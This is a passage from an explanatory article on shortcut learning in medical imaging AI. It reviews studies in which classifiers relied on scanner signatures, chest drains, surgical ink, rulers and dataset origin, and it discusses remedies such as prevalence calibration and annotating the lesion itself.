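The study's perfect score was for identifying the scanner from the image, but later papers have sometimes overstated the finding. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, cites the study as a case of scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy.

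A model that relies on patient and process information can also mislead a doctor who has the same information. If the score is high partly because the patient is old and has fallen, a doctor who raises the estimate again for age and the fall counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the patient variables together. The loss in ranking was small, but AUC does not measure whether double counting made the probabilities too extreme.

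### A fracture model that kept its accuracy

The same paper contains a counterexample. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) described a model built at the University of Adelaide in Australia, which had an AUC of 0.994. Gale and Luke Oakden-Rayner, another of the model's developers, joined the Mount Sinai researchers to repeat the matching experiment on the model's test results. The AUC was 0.99 on a random selection of test patients and still 0.99 on the most fully matched selection, with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.0. If the model had depended on the matched variables, its AUC should have fallen.

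The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was less thorough than the one at Mount Sinai. The model might have relied on an unrecorded cue, but that cue would have to separate patients with and without fractures almost perfectly. At Mount Sinai, where fracture was more strongly linked to hospital routine, the process-of-care variables reached only 0.89. More likely, the Adelaide model mostly detected fractures, which would mean that neural networks do not always prefer a shortcut. The experiment used Adelaide's own test patients, so it does not show how the model would perform elsewhere.

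Badgeley and colleagues give several possible reasons for the difference. Gale and colleagues had more training images, and 12% of them showed a fracture, so their network trained on several times as many fractures. People had checked some of their labels. All their patients came from emergency departments. The Mount Sinai images also came from wards and outpatient clinics, so hospital routine could differ more between patients with and without fractures.

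The Adelaide model also processed images differently. One network located the hip joint and cropped the X-ray around it, and a second network examined the crop at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Cropping removes the image's edges, where tokens and lettering usually are, and the higher resolution preserves fine fracture lines. Because the two projects differed in so many ways, readers cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered most.

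Cropping alone is unlikely to be enough, because the hospital signature in the chest X-rays extended over most of the image and a crop would still contain much of it. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study that hid different parts of medical images from neural networks, found a related problem in photographs of the eye: a network can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature there.

### Diet from knee X-rays

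Researchers can expose shortcuts by training a model on a task that should be impossible. In 2024 Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of joint disease. They trained networks to predict which patients did not drink beer, in addition to the refried beans task mentioned earlier. ZME Science, a news site, reported accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer, but these figures are probably AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73.

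Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the results were not "mere chance", but they did not conclude that knees contain information about diet. Networks could also predict which clinic took the X-ray with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. If people at one clinic eat more beans than people at another, a network that recognizes the clinic can do better than chance at predicting who eats beans.

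Some of the signal may come from the patient's body rather than the equipment. Men and women differ in their bones and, on average, in how much they drink, so a network could predict beer drinking from sex. Removing scanner marks would not eliminate this shortcut. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove the biases had only marginal success. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that a network prevented from using one cue would start using another that it had not used before.

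The study is a warning mainly for researchers who use neural networks to discover new links between images and health. The bean result is absurd enough that readers can tell the network used a shortcut. If a network used the same clinic signature to predict a plausible condition, with the same moderate AUC, researchers might mistake the result for a medical discovery.

### Devices of the same model

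Devices can differ even when every hospital uses the same model. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four devices of the same model used for photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. They found differences in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane that touches the skin. One device had broken sensors that left streaks in its images.

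The main experiments used calf images of 295 people, about half healthy and half with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Each person was imaged on one of two devices. After the researchers applied five corrections to remove the visible differences between the devices, a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. Even on patches of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUC was 0.98 with images at several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one.

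Next, they trained networks to detect the disease, selecting the patients for each so that illness and device were linked to a different degree. For one network, the link had a strength of 0.5, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people and equal use of the devices, that corresponds to 75% of the people on one device being sick and 25% on the other. That network did well on test patients with the same imbalance, but its AUC fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed the link. It tended to classify people as sick if they had been imaged on the first device and healthy if on the second.

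Bias was measurable when the link between disease and device had a strength of only 0.25, a split of roughly 62% to 38%, which could arise by accident in a small study. Bender and colleagues point out that the disease was much harder to detect than the device. Without the link, networks detected the disease with an AUC of about 0.77. A weak link might cause less bias where the disease is easier to see or the devices are harder to tell apart.

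Networks trained on balanced data performed about equally well on both devices. Their early layers still contained a good deal of information about the device, but that information had little apparent effect on the diagnosis.

The two devices were different versions of the same model, so some of their differences may come from the version rather than the individual machine. The researchers also warn that a single-device study could have the same problem. Sensors wear out and software changes, so if a team scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers months later, a network may be able to separate the two groups by changes in the machine.

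## Chest drains in pneumothorax detection, from 2017

The best-documented shortcut that comes from treatment rather than equipment is the chest drain in X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax, which is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall. The air may enter through an injury, during a medical procedure, or when a small blister on the lung bursts. Part or all of the lung then collapses, which can kill the patient if nobody notices in time. *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025) describes the typical sign on an X-ray as a sharp black region along the edge of the lung with no blood vessels visible.

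Doctors may just monitor a small pneumothorax, but for a larger one they often insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out so the lung can expand again. A patient may have only one X-ray before the drain goes in but many afterwards, because staff use X-rays to check the tube and the lung's recovery, and intensive care units often take one every day. An archive can therefore hold more images of treated pneumothorax than untreated, with the same label for both. But a detector is most needed for untreated patients, who have no drain.

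### The audit of ChestX-ray14

Repeat images make up much of ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that CheXNet's developers used. About 7% of its patients supplied 45% of its images. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, criticized the labels in a December 2017 blog post. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces X-rays with wrong or doubtful labels from that post. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports the full audit. Oakden-Rayner first looked through about 100 images per label, then drew a fresh random sample of 50 per label, about 700 in all, and judged whether each of these showed the labeled finding.

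The audit measured positive predictive value, the share of images given a label that actually show the finding. Under a permissive rule that accepted any plausible sign, this was 60% for pneumonia, 70% for an enlarged heart and 14% for emphysema. Under a rule closer to normal clinical practice, the figures fell to 50%, 52% and 10%. The dataset's creators had reported 66% for pneumonia and 100% for an enlarged heart, after testing their labelling software on a different collection. Most of the emphysema labels were wrong because the word has two meanings. It usually refers to damaged air spaces in the lungs, but 86% of these images showed air under the skin, which doctors call subcutaneous emphysema.

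The audit had only one reader, and it could not measure how many findings the labels missed. It still exposed label errors that an ordinary test on held-out images would miss, because the labels on those images contain the same errors as the training labels. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, adds that images from other hospitals are often labelled the same way, so external validation can miss the errors too.

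The pneumothorax labels looked much better, at 90% correct, but 80% of the positive images contained a chest drain, and in many of those the lung no longer looked collapsed. Oakden-Rayner apparently counted the labels on such images as correct, since the figure could hardly have been so high otherwise. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. If 80% of the 50 sampled images had drains, that 60% is based on about ten images.

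### Three ways to measure hidden stratification

An overall score can hide poor results for a subgroup, such as untreated patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, proposed three ways to detect this problem.

In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test set. The researchers did this for the Adelaide hip fracture model, which had kept its AUC of 0.99 on matched patients. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Even a model that appears not to rely on shortcuts can therefore do worse on the cases doctors are most likely to miss. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and cannot reveal a subgroup that nobody thought to list.

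Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed false alarms and missed cases from a reproduction of CheXNet and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. Because 80% of the cases had drains, treated patients dominated the overall figure. If both groups were compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC should be the weighted average, 0.91, so the published figures may not all describe the same images. An auditor can only find patterns that people recognize, and may overlook rare ones.

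Algorithmic measurement uses software to search for subgroups. The researchers used a clustering program to group all the test images labelled with pneumothorax by the similarity of the network's internal features. They compared a group where the network made many errors with one where it made few. Drains appeared in 17% of the first group and 84% of the second, so a person inspecting both would probably have noticed the difference. On a collection of arm X-rays, the same method did not separate images with metal implants from the rest, although the network made unusually few errors on those images.

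The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains. Untreated cases were rarer in the training data, may be harder to see, and had worse labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues repeat the audit's finding that only 60% of pneumothorax labels were correct for images without drains. If the other 40% scored no higher than ordinary healthy patients, a network with an AUC of 0.95 on the genuine untreated cases would score 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Label errors alone could explain the 0.77, so researchers needed a test with better labels.

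### X-rays from Munich

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) provided such a test in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*. They collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a university hospital in Munich, and people checked each image for a pneumothorax, its size and any chest tubes. Of these images, 677 showed a pneumothorax on one side of the chest, 83 on both sides and 2,302 showed none. Tubes appeared in 74.9% of the one-sided cases and 12.7% of the images without a pneumothorax. Algorithms trained only on public data, with no marks showing where the disease was, had an AUC of at most 0.778.

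Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet on a larger set of about 6,250 X-rays from the same hospital. When they compared treated cases with healthy patients who had no tube, the AUC was between 0.801 and 0.875, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. When they compared untreated cases with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, the AUC fell to between 0.483 and 0.593. Even when the gap between lung and chest wall was more than 2 cm, it was only 0.550, not significantly better than chance. This is much stronger evidence that the network relied on tubes, because mislabelled images cannot easily explain so large a drop.

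CheXNet was also tested on 563 emergency department X-rays of upright patients, with no tubes or other foreign material in the picture. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, well below the 0.889 in the original publication. The combined ratings of three radiology residents had an AUC of 0.964, and those of three residents from other specialties had an AUC of 0.837. CheXNet's AUCs for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs were higher than in the original publication, so it did not fail on these images in general.

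Rueckel and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by showing a network where the disease was. Annotators outlined the pocket of air between the edge of the collapsed lung and the chest wall. One part of the network learned to draw this outline, and a second part then estimated the probability of pneumothorax. A network that has to find the edge of the lung benefits less from detecting a chest drain. The method also does not require knowing in advance which shortcuts the data contain.

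The final version had an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.778 for the earlier algorithms, although it was trained on fewer images. Its AUC was still higher for one-sided cases with tubes (0.892) than for those without (0.831), but the difference was no longer significant when the pneumothorax gap was larger than 1 cm.

The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Several new clinics also supplied 58% of the final network's training data, including about 3% from the Munich hospital itself. An intermediate version had a similar design and outlines for 47% of its positive cases, but used only public images. It scored 0.726 overall and 0.601 on untreated cases, so partial outlining did not solve the problem. The study did not include a network trained on the new clinics' images without outlines, which would have separated the two effects. Several of its authors worked for Siemens Healthineers,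 a maker of X-ray equipment.

### Why an informative drain can still mislead

A drain is arguably a legitimate clue, since patients who have one are much more likely to have a pneumothorax. In the Munich data, a rule based only on the presence of a drain would have a sensitivity of 0.749 for one-sided cases and a specificity of 0.873. Its AUC would be the average of the two, about 0.81, which is better than the 0.778 of the algorithms trained on public data. Such a rule could be useful for sorting old images by diagnosis.

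The rule is useless for finding a pneumothorax that doctors have missed. Patients without a drain would all get the same score, so the AUC among them would be 0.5. If a patient has a drain, a doctor has already made a diagnosis and acted on it. Doctors may still want to know whether a treated lung has expanded again, but the rule can't tell them because the drain is visible either way.

Reliance on drains could also delay urgent care. At the Munich hospital, the average time between taking an X-ray that showed a pneumothorax and reporting it was 90 minutes, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that software could shorten the wait by moving suspicious images to the front of the queue. A model that relied on drains would tend to put treated patients ahead of untreated ones.

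### Commercial detectors

Results for research networks do not necessarily apply to commercial products, whose makers may use better labels or outlines. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports an AUC of 0.830 for one such product, AI-Rad Companion, in a group where 2% of patients had a pneumothorax. This overall score does not show whether the product detects collapsed lungs well or detects chest drains moderately well.

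More direct evidence comes from *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), which tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The study used CT scans taken within six hours of each X-ray to establish which patients had a pneumothorax, and counted each side of the chest separately. CXR-AID found 76 of 114 cases. It detected 34 of the 50 cases with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of the 64 without one (66%).

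The near-equal figures are weak evidence that CXR-AID did not rely on drains, because the case numbers are small and the comparison does not adjust for pneumothorax size. Drains shrink a pneumothorax, and CXR-AID detected about 97% of those wider than 35 mm on CT but only 45% of the smaller ones. If the treated cases were smaller, a detector that ignored drains should have detected a smaller share of them, and a modest benefit from the drains could have hidden that difference. A fairer test would compare treated and untreated cases of the same size and check how often drains trigger false alarms in patients without a pneumothorax.

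### Labelling drains

Such tests require knowing which images contain a drain, and the large public datasets seldom record this. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, found that people without medical training can supply much of this information. Two of the researchers studied guides to reading X-rays, then independently marked drains in ChestX-ray14 images labelled with pneumothorax. They kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. They also labelled four kinds of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The best drain detector trained on their ChestX-ray14 labels had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 against a radiologist's labels.

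But all the ChestX-ray14 images they labelled came from the pneumothorax group. Researchers have had to rely on software to identify drains in other patients. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent trained a drain detector on the same labels. The detector found every drain in the held-out images and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The researchers then applied it to all of ChestX-ray14 and to images from other hospitals. Nobody checked those predictions by hand, and a detector trained only on pneumothorax patients may make more mistakes on other patients.

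Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) encountered this difficulty in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. MedCLIP is a model trained on X-rays and medical text. The researchers left its image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. Each probe learned to predict pneumothorax from the features at its depth. They then measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

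The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, and it was overconfident in both groups. Through the first 13 blocks of the network, confidence was low and similar for all patients. After that, it rose most for patients with pneumothorax. Among patients without pneumothorax, it was higher for those with a drain. In earlier experiments, another group had found that small artificial marks affected confidence at a similar depth, so Pedersen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the network used drains as a shortcut.

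This is only suggestive, because patients with drains differ from other patients in many ways. The small gap in AUC is not reassuring, because the study appears to compare patients with drains only to other patients with drains. If so, a drain could not help the model tell them apart. The drain labels are also doubtful. Software had marked drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax, compared with 12.7% among the bedridden Munich patients, which suggests many false positives. The researchers also show three images labelled "no drain" in which a small drain is visible.

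### Correcting scores for each drain group

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats the shortcut as a calibration problem. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group, so that its average score matches the share of patients in that group who have the disease. If 75% of the training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax and 25% of those without a drain do, the model learns to start from a higher estimate for patients with a drain. The remedy is to adjust the scores as if the disease were equally common in both groups.

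The adjustment is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If π is the prevalence in a patient's group and π* is a reference prevalence for everyone, then

corrected odds = original odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

With π* at 50%, the formula divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for patients without one. Suppose a patient with a drain has a score of 0.80 and a patient without one has a score of 0.60. The correction changes their odds from 4 and 1.5 to 1.33 and 4.5, which correspond to scores of 0.57 and 0.82, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

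In practice, Kina and Petersen estimate the correction from data:

1. They train the model in the usual way.
2. They divide a separate set of patients into those with a drain and those without.
3. For each group they fit a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities, weighting the patients so that sick and healthy people count equally.
4. For each new patient, they find out whether there is a drain and apply that group's curve.

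The method does not change the network, so it also works with foundation models whose weights developers cannot or do not want to adjust. The researchers tested it on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with training data in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. In half of the test set, all patients with pneumothorax had drains and the others did not, which matched the shortcut. In the other half, the pattern was reversed. The table shows the AUC for a conventional network (DenseNet) and two foundation models.

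| Model | Shortcut holds, before | Shortcut reversed, before | Shortcut holds, after | Shortcut reversed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Before the correction, DenseNet usually ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them, which is why its AUC was far below 0.5. Afterwards it scored 0.73 on both halves, so it had also learned something about the disease itself. The drain had produced most of the earlier score of 0.995, so the drop to 0.73 is not a real loss of diagnostic skill. For the two foundation models, the correction seems to have gone too far. They now do better when the shortcut is reversed, as if a drain were evidence against pneumothorax.

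The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, but this does not make such a small group of patients more representative. They labeled the drains with another classifier, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, although they kept only the images on which it was most confident. A hospital using the method would also need to know whether each new patient has a drain, and would apply the wrong curve if it got this wrong.

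A more basic limit in finding missed cases is that the method keeps patients within each group in the same order, as long as each group's curve rises with the original score. The correction can move an untreated patient ahead of treated ones in a queue, or above the threshold for an alarm, but it doesn't change the AUC among patients without drains. Improving that AUC requires a model that is better at detecting the collapsed lung.

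## Ink, rulers and stickers in skin images, from 2017

A ruler or a spot of ink in a photograph of skin often shows that a doctor was worried enough about a mole to measure or mark it, much as a chest drain shows that a doctor has already treated the patient. The main worry is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, which can look much like a common mole (nevus).

### How doctors photograph a mole

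Some skin images are ordinary photographs, taken from varying distances and angles. Others are dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a dermatoscope. This instrument magnifies and lights the skin and removes reflections from its surface, according to *Skin Lesion Analysis towards Melanoma Detection Using Deep Learning Network*. It can be attached to a camera, as it was for the New York images in *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues*.

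Melanomas are usually larger than benign lesions, so doctors often put a ruler in the picture. In a survey reported by Dermatology Times, 92% of dermatologists and 22% of participants from internal medicine carried a ruler, and everyone judged a lesion's diameter most accurately when the photograph included one. Doctors also mark suspicious lesions with gentian violet, a blue-purple surgical ink, to find the spot again. If they use ink and rulers more often for lesions that look dangerous, both will appear more often around melanomas than around nevi in an image archive.

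Some researchers discard marked images. The study with the New York images excluded those with ink, hair or several other features, which reduced its dataset from 668 images to 349. Results from such a dataset do not apply to marked lesions.

### The ruler story

In the best-known example, Stanford University researchers trained a network on nearly 130,000 images of skin disease, and it did about as well as the 21 dermatologists they tested it against (Stanford News, 2017).

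Roberto Novoa, who worked on Stanford's skin lesion network, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the network was more likely to call a lesion cancer if there was a ruler in the image. He attributed this to the team's dataset, in which images with rulers were more likely to be malignant. The paper usually cited for this finding is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a comment on two letters to a journal that Novoa also worked on. One of those letters, *Automated Dermatological Diagnosis* (Navarrete-Dechent, Dusza and colleagues, 2018), concerned a different group's skin classifier.

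Novoa gave no figures and did not describe a comparison of the same lesions with and without a ruler, although people often retell this as a controlled experiment. The observation alone does not prove that the network used the ruler. If 60% of lesions photographed with a ruler were malignant, and 20% of the others, a perfect classifier that ignored rulers would still call 60% of the first group malignant and 20% of the second.

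Reliance on rulers would matter most outside the clinic. Novoa hoped that people would eventually check their own moles with a phone. Few of them would put a ruler in the photo, so a network that relied on rulers might score their melanomas too low.

### The same mole with and without ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested how ink markings affect a network's diagnoses, the kind of test missing from the ruler story. They used a network already approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet markings, and also cropped images by hand to remove the ink. The number of false alarms in the table is calculated from the specificity.

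| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 nevi | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores and more than tripled the number of false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary surgery. Sensitivity rose by only one melanoma, from 22 detected to 23.

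AUC fell much less than specificity because most melanomas still scored higher than most nevi, even though ink raised the scores of many nevi above the alarm threshold. Reporting only the AUC would have made the ink look like a minor problem.

Photographing the same lesion with and without ink isolates the ink's effect. In an archive, the marked and unmarked lesions belong to different patients, and the marked ones probably look more dangerous. Here, the patient, lesion and diagnosis are the same in both images, so they cannot explain a change in the score. Apart from the ink, the images differ only in small ways, such as a slight change in angle or lighting. These differences should lower scores about as often as they raise them, so they are very unlikely to have produced 41 extra false alarms.

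This is direct evidence that adding ink changed a marketed product's answers, but it does not establish why. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common around melanomas in the training images. The network may instead have mistaken the ink for the blue areas that some melanomas contain, which would be an error but not a learned link between ink and cancer. The researchers' heat maps associated the blue markings with the false alarms, which is consistent with either explanation.

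The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, and ink cannot explain this because neither set contained any. Cropping removes most of the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. Something else outside the lesion may have been raising the scores, or the network may have classified lesions better when they appeared larger.

This network still detected 22 of the 23 melanomas when there was no ink, unlike a network that misses patients who have no chest drain. But with so few melanomas, the confidence interval for that sensitivity extends down to 79%.

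### Scale bars

Many dermoscopic images contain a scale bar, a small printed ruler whose design varies between manufacturers. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six scale bar designs to existing images, which kept the angle and lighting the same. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder Systems, on 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, apparently the lesions from the 2019 study.

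Without a scale bar, sensitivity was 87.0%, specificity was 87.9% and the AUC was 0.953. Four of the six scale bar designs reduced specificity significantly, to between 0% and 43.9%. False alarms rose from 13 to at least 60 with these four designs, and with the worst one the classifier flagged all 107 nevi. Sensitivity never exceeded 95.7%, so the classifier still missed at least one melanoma with that design. Two designs also lowered the AUC significantly, one of them to 0.520, which is close to chance.

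The other two designs did not significantly reduce specificity. If the classifier had learned a general rule that rulers indicate cancer, all six designs should have raised its scores. It may instead have reacted to particular shapes or positions, whether or not these had accompanied melanomas in its training data. The digital editing may also explain part of the effect, because a pasted scale bar can look different from one photographed through the lens.

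Winkler and colleagues recommend avoiding scale bars in images meant for such classifiers, unless developers have taken specific measures against the effect. Both Winkler studies tested software that is now several years old, and later versions may respond differently. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a classifier in Australian primary care clinics. A clinic study can measure accuracy in ordinary use, but a classifier could be accurate overall even if ink still raised some of its scores. Developers could check for this by running paired images, like those in the Winkler studies, through each new version.

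### Networks that never saw the lesion

Researchers can also test whether a dataset contains useful clues outside the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues used two public collections that dominated research at the time. They took 2,594 images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which gathers images from clinics in several countries, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

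They covered more of each image in three steps. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Then they hid the outline behind a black box. Finally they enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the image. At each step they trained new networks on the covered images and tested them on other images covered in the same way.

*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) repeated the steps, except that it replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every picture had the same surroundings. The table shows the AUCs from both studies.

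| Lesion | ISIC, original surroundings | ISIC, averaged surroundings | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, original surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Behind a box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
| Behind a box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

Even with the largest box, the networks did much better than chance. As a check, the researchers trained a network on completely blank images, and its AUC was 0.50, the level expected by chance.

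The 2019 paper stresses that 0.71 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved in an earlier benchmark. That comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, and the networks had trained either on images from the same archive as their test images or on a collection that may share that archive's biases.

The largest box did not remove all medical information either. The researchers used a bigger box if a lesion did not fit in the standard one, so the size of the box still showed which lesions were very large. Size is a real sign of melanoma, though an unreliable one in these collections because photographers did not use a standard magnification. The box was also centred on the lesion, so it showed where the lesion was. With averaged surroundings, the size and position of the box were almost the only differences left between images, and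 the AUC was still 0.598. The increase from 0.598 to 0.711 is therefore a better measure of what the surroundings contributed.

These experiments show that the ISIC images contain clues outside the lesion that a network could use to perform better. They don't show that a network that can see the lesion relies on those clues, because the researchers trained separate networks for the covered images. The top row of the table comes closer to showing reliance, since networks that could see the lesion did better with the original surroundings than with averaged ones. This suggests that they used some information from the surroundings. Some of that use may have been legitimate, because the skin around a lesion can help with a diagnosis.

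The clues also worked on another collection. Networks trained on ISIC images with the largest box did as well on the Atlas as on ISIC itself. Testing on a second collection may therefore miss the problem, as with chest drains.

In a further experiment, Bissoto and colleagues also gave the networks maps of five structures that dermatologists look for inside a lesion, but performance did not improve. Networks trained only on such maps did worse than networks trained only on the surrounding skin. The maps were less detailed than a dermatologist's assessment, which may partly explain this.

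### Which clues the networks found

The covered images could not show whether ink, rulers or something less visible had helped the networks. For the 2020 study, the researchers labelled seven features by hand in all 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. On the full ISIC images, networks detected rulers and patches with an AUC of 0.982 and ink with an AUC of 0.978. But all seven features were at most modestly correlated with malignancy.

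Bissoto and colleagues say the networks may have combined several weak clues, but they think the main clues were more likely differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see. A later dataset audit called G-AUDIT flagged cameras as well as rulers. The correlations may also depend on which images researchers choose. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites work by Mikołajczyk and colleagues that found a strong correlation between lesion type and features such as rulers and black frames.

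The 2020 study split the images so that the seven features were strongly linked to malignancy in the training data, with the link reversed in the test data. Two networks trained in the usual way had AUCs of 0.526 and 0.447 on this test, although they had done very well on images with the original link. Trying to make the second network unlearn the seven features during training raised its AUC only to 0.514. The test deliberately exaggerates the correlations, so it shows that networks can rely on such features but doesn't measure how much they do so in ordinary data.

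### Coloured patches

Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations Are Useful*, studied coloured patches on benign images in the ISIC archive. A patch creates the opposite risk to ink, because a network could learn that it means the lesion is harmless. The network might then score a melanoma beside a patch too low, and a missed melanoma is more dangerous than a false alarm. During training, the researchers penalised the network for using the patches as well as for wrong answers.

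A network discouraged from using the patch itself may still pick up other traces of it. In the 2020 study by Bissoto and colleagues, networks could still identify images with patches when a box covered 90% of the picture, with an AUC of 0.979. Another network was given only a box over the lesion and averaged surroundings, which hid the patches. Its internal features still grouped images with patches together, apparently because of the lesion's position in the picture. Photographers may have moved the lesion off centre to make room for the patch.

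## COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays and CT, from 2020

In many of the first COVID-19 datasets, the origin of an X-ray perfectly predicted its label, whereas ink and rulers in the skin archives were only loosely linked to the diagnosis.

Researchers built the covid-19 imaging datasets in a hurry. In early 2020, many places had too few RT-PCR tests, the standard swab tests for the virus's genetic material, and some results took days. Almost every hospital has an X-ray machine, so a neural network that recognized covid-19 on an X-ray could have helped staff decide whom to isolate first.

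Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, list several early results that looked excellent. One group reported 98% accuracy with only 50 COVID-19 images and 50 healthy ones. Another reported 92% for COVID-Net, a network it had designed for the task, but on a test set with only 31 COVID-19 images.

### Assembling the first datasets

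The main public source of COVID-19 X-rays became GitHub-COVID, a repository that Cohen and colleagues compiled from figures in scientific publications and from websites. It held 144 frontal X-rays when Maguolo and Nanni used it, and 408 from 262 patients in a version used a few months later.

For images without covid-19, researchers used older archives such as the NIH's ChestX-ray14. Another popular choice was a set of X-rays from children aged one to five, who were either healthy or had pneumonia. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found that 16 of the 61 papers they reviewed in detail used this set, often without mentioning the patients' ages. Since the covid-19 patients were adults, a network could get nearly every answer right by telling adults from children. The 50 healthy images used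 for the 98% result came from the children's set.

Positive images copied from journal articles tended to show unusual or severe cases, and had usually lost detail through compression. Anyone could upload images to many of the repositories, so nobody could be sure that all the patients labelled positive had COVID-19.

Researchers also merged public collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets. One such dataset combined several collections, and its creators did not realize that one of them already contained another. A team using it could train and test a network on the same images while believing they came from different places. One team reported an external validation on a dataset that included both collections it had trained on.

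Some differences between image sources are hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, an early public dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method finds only the properties its networks are designed to detect.

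### When the source matches the label

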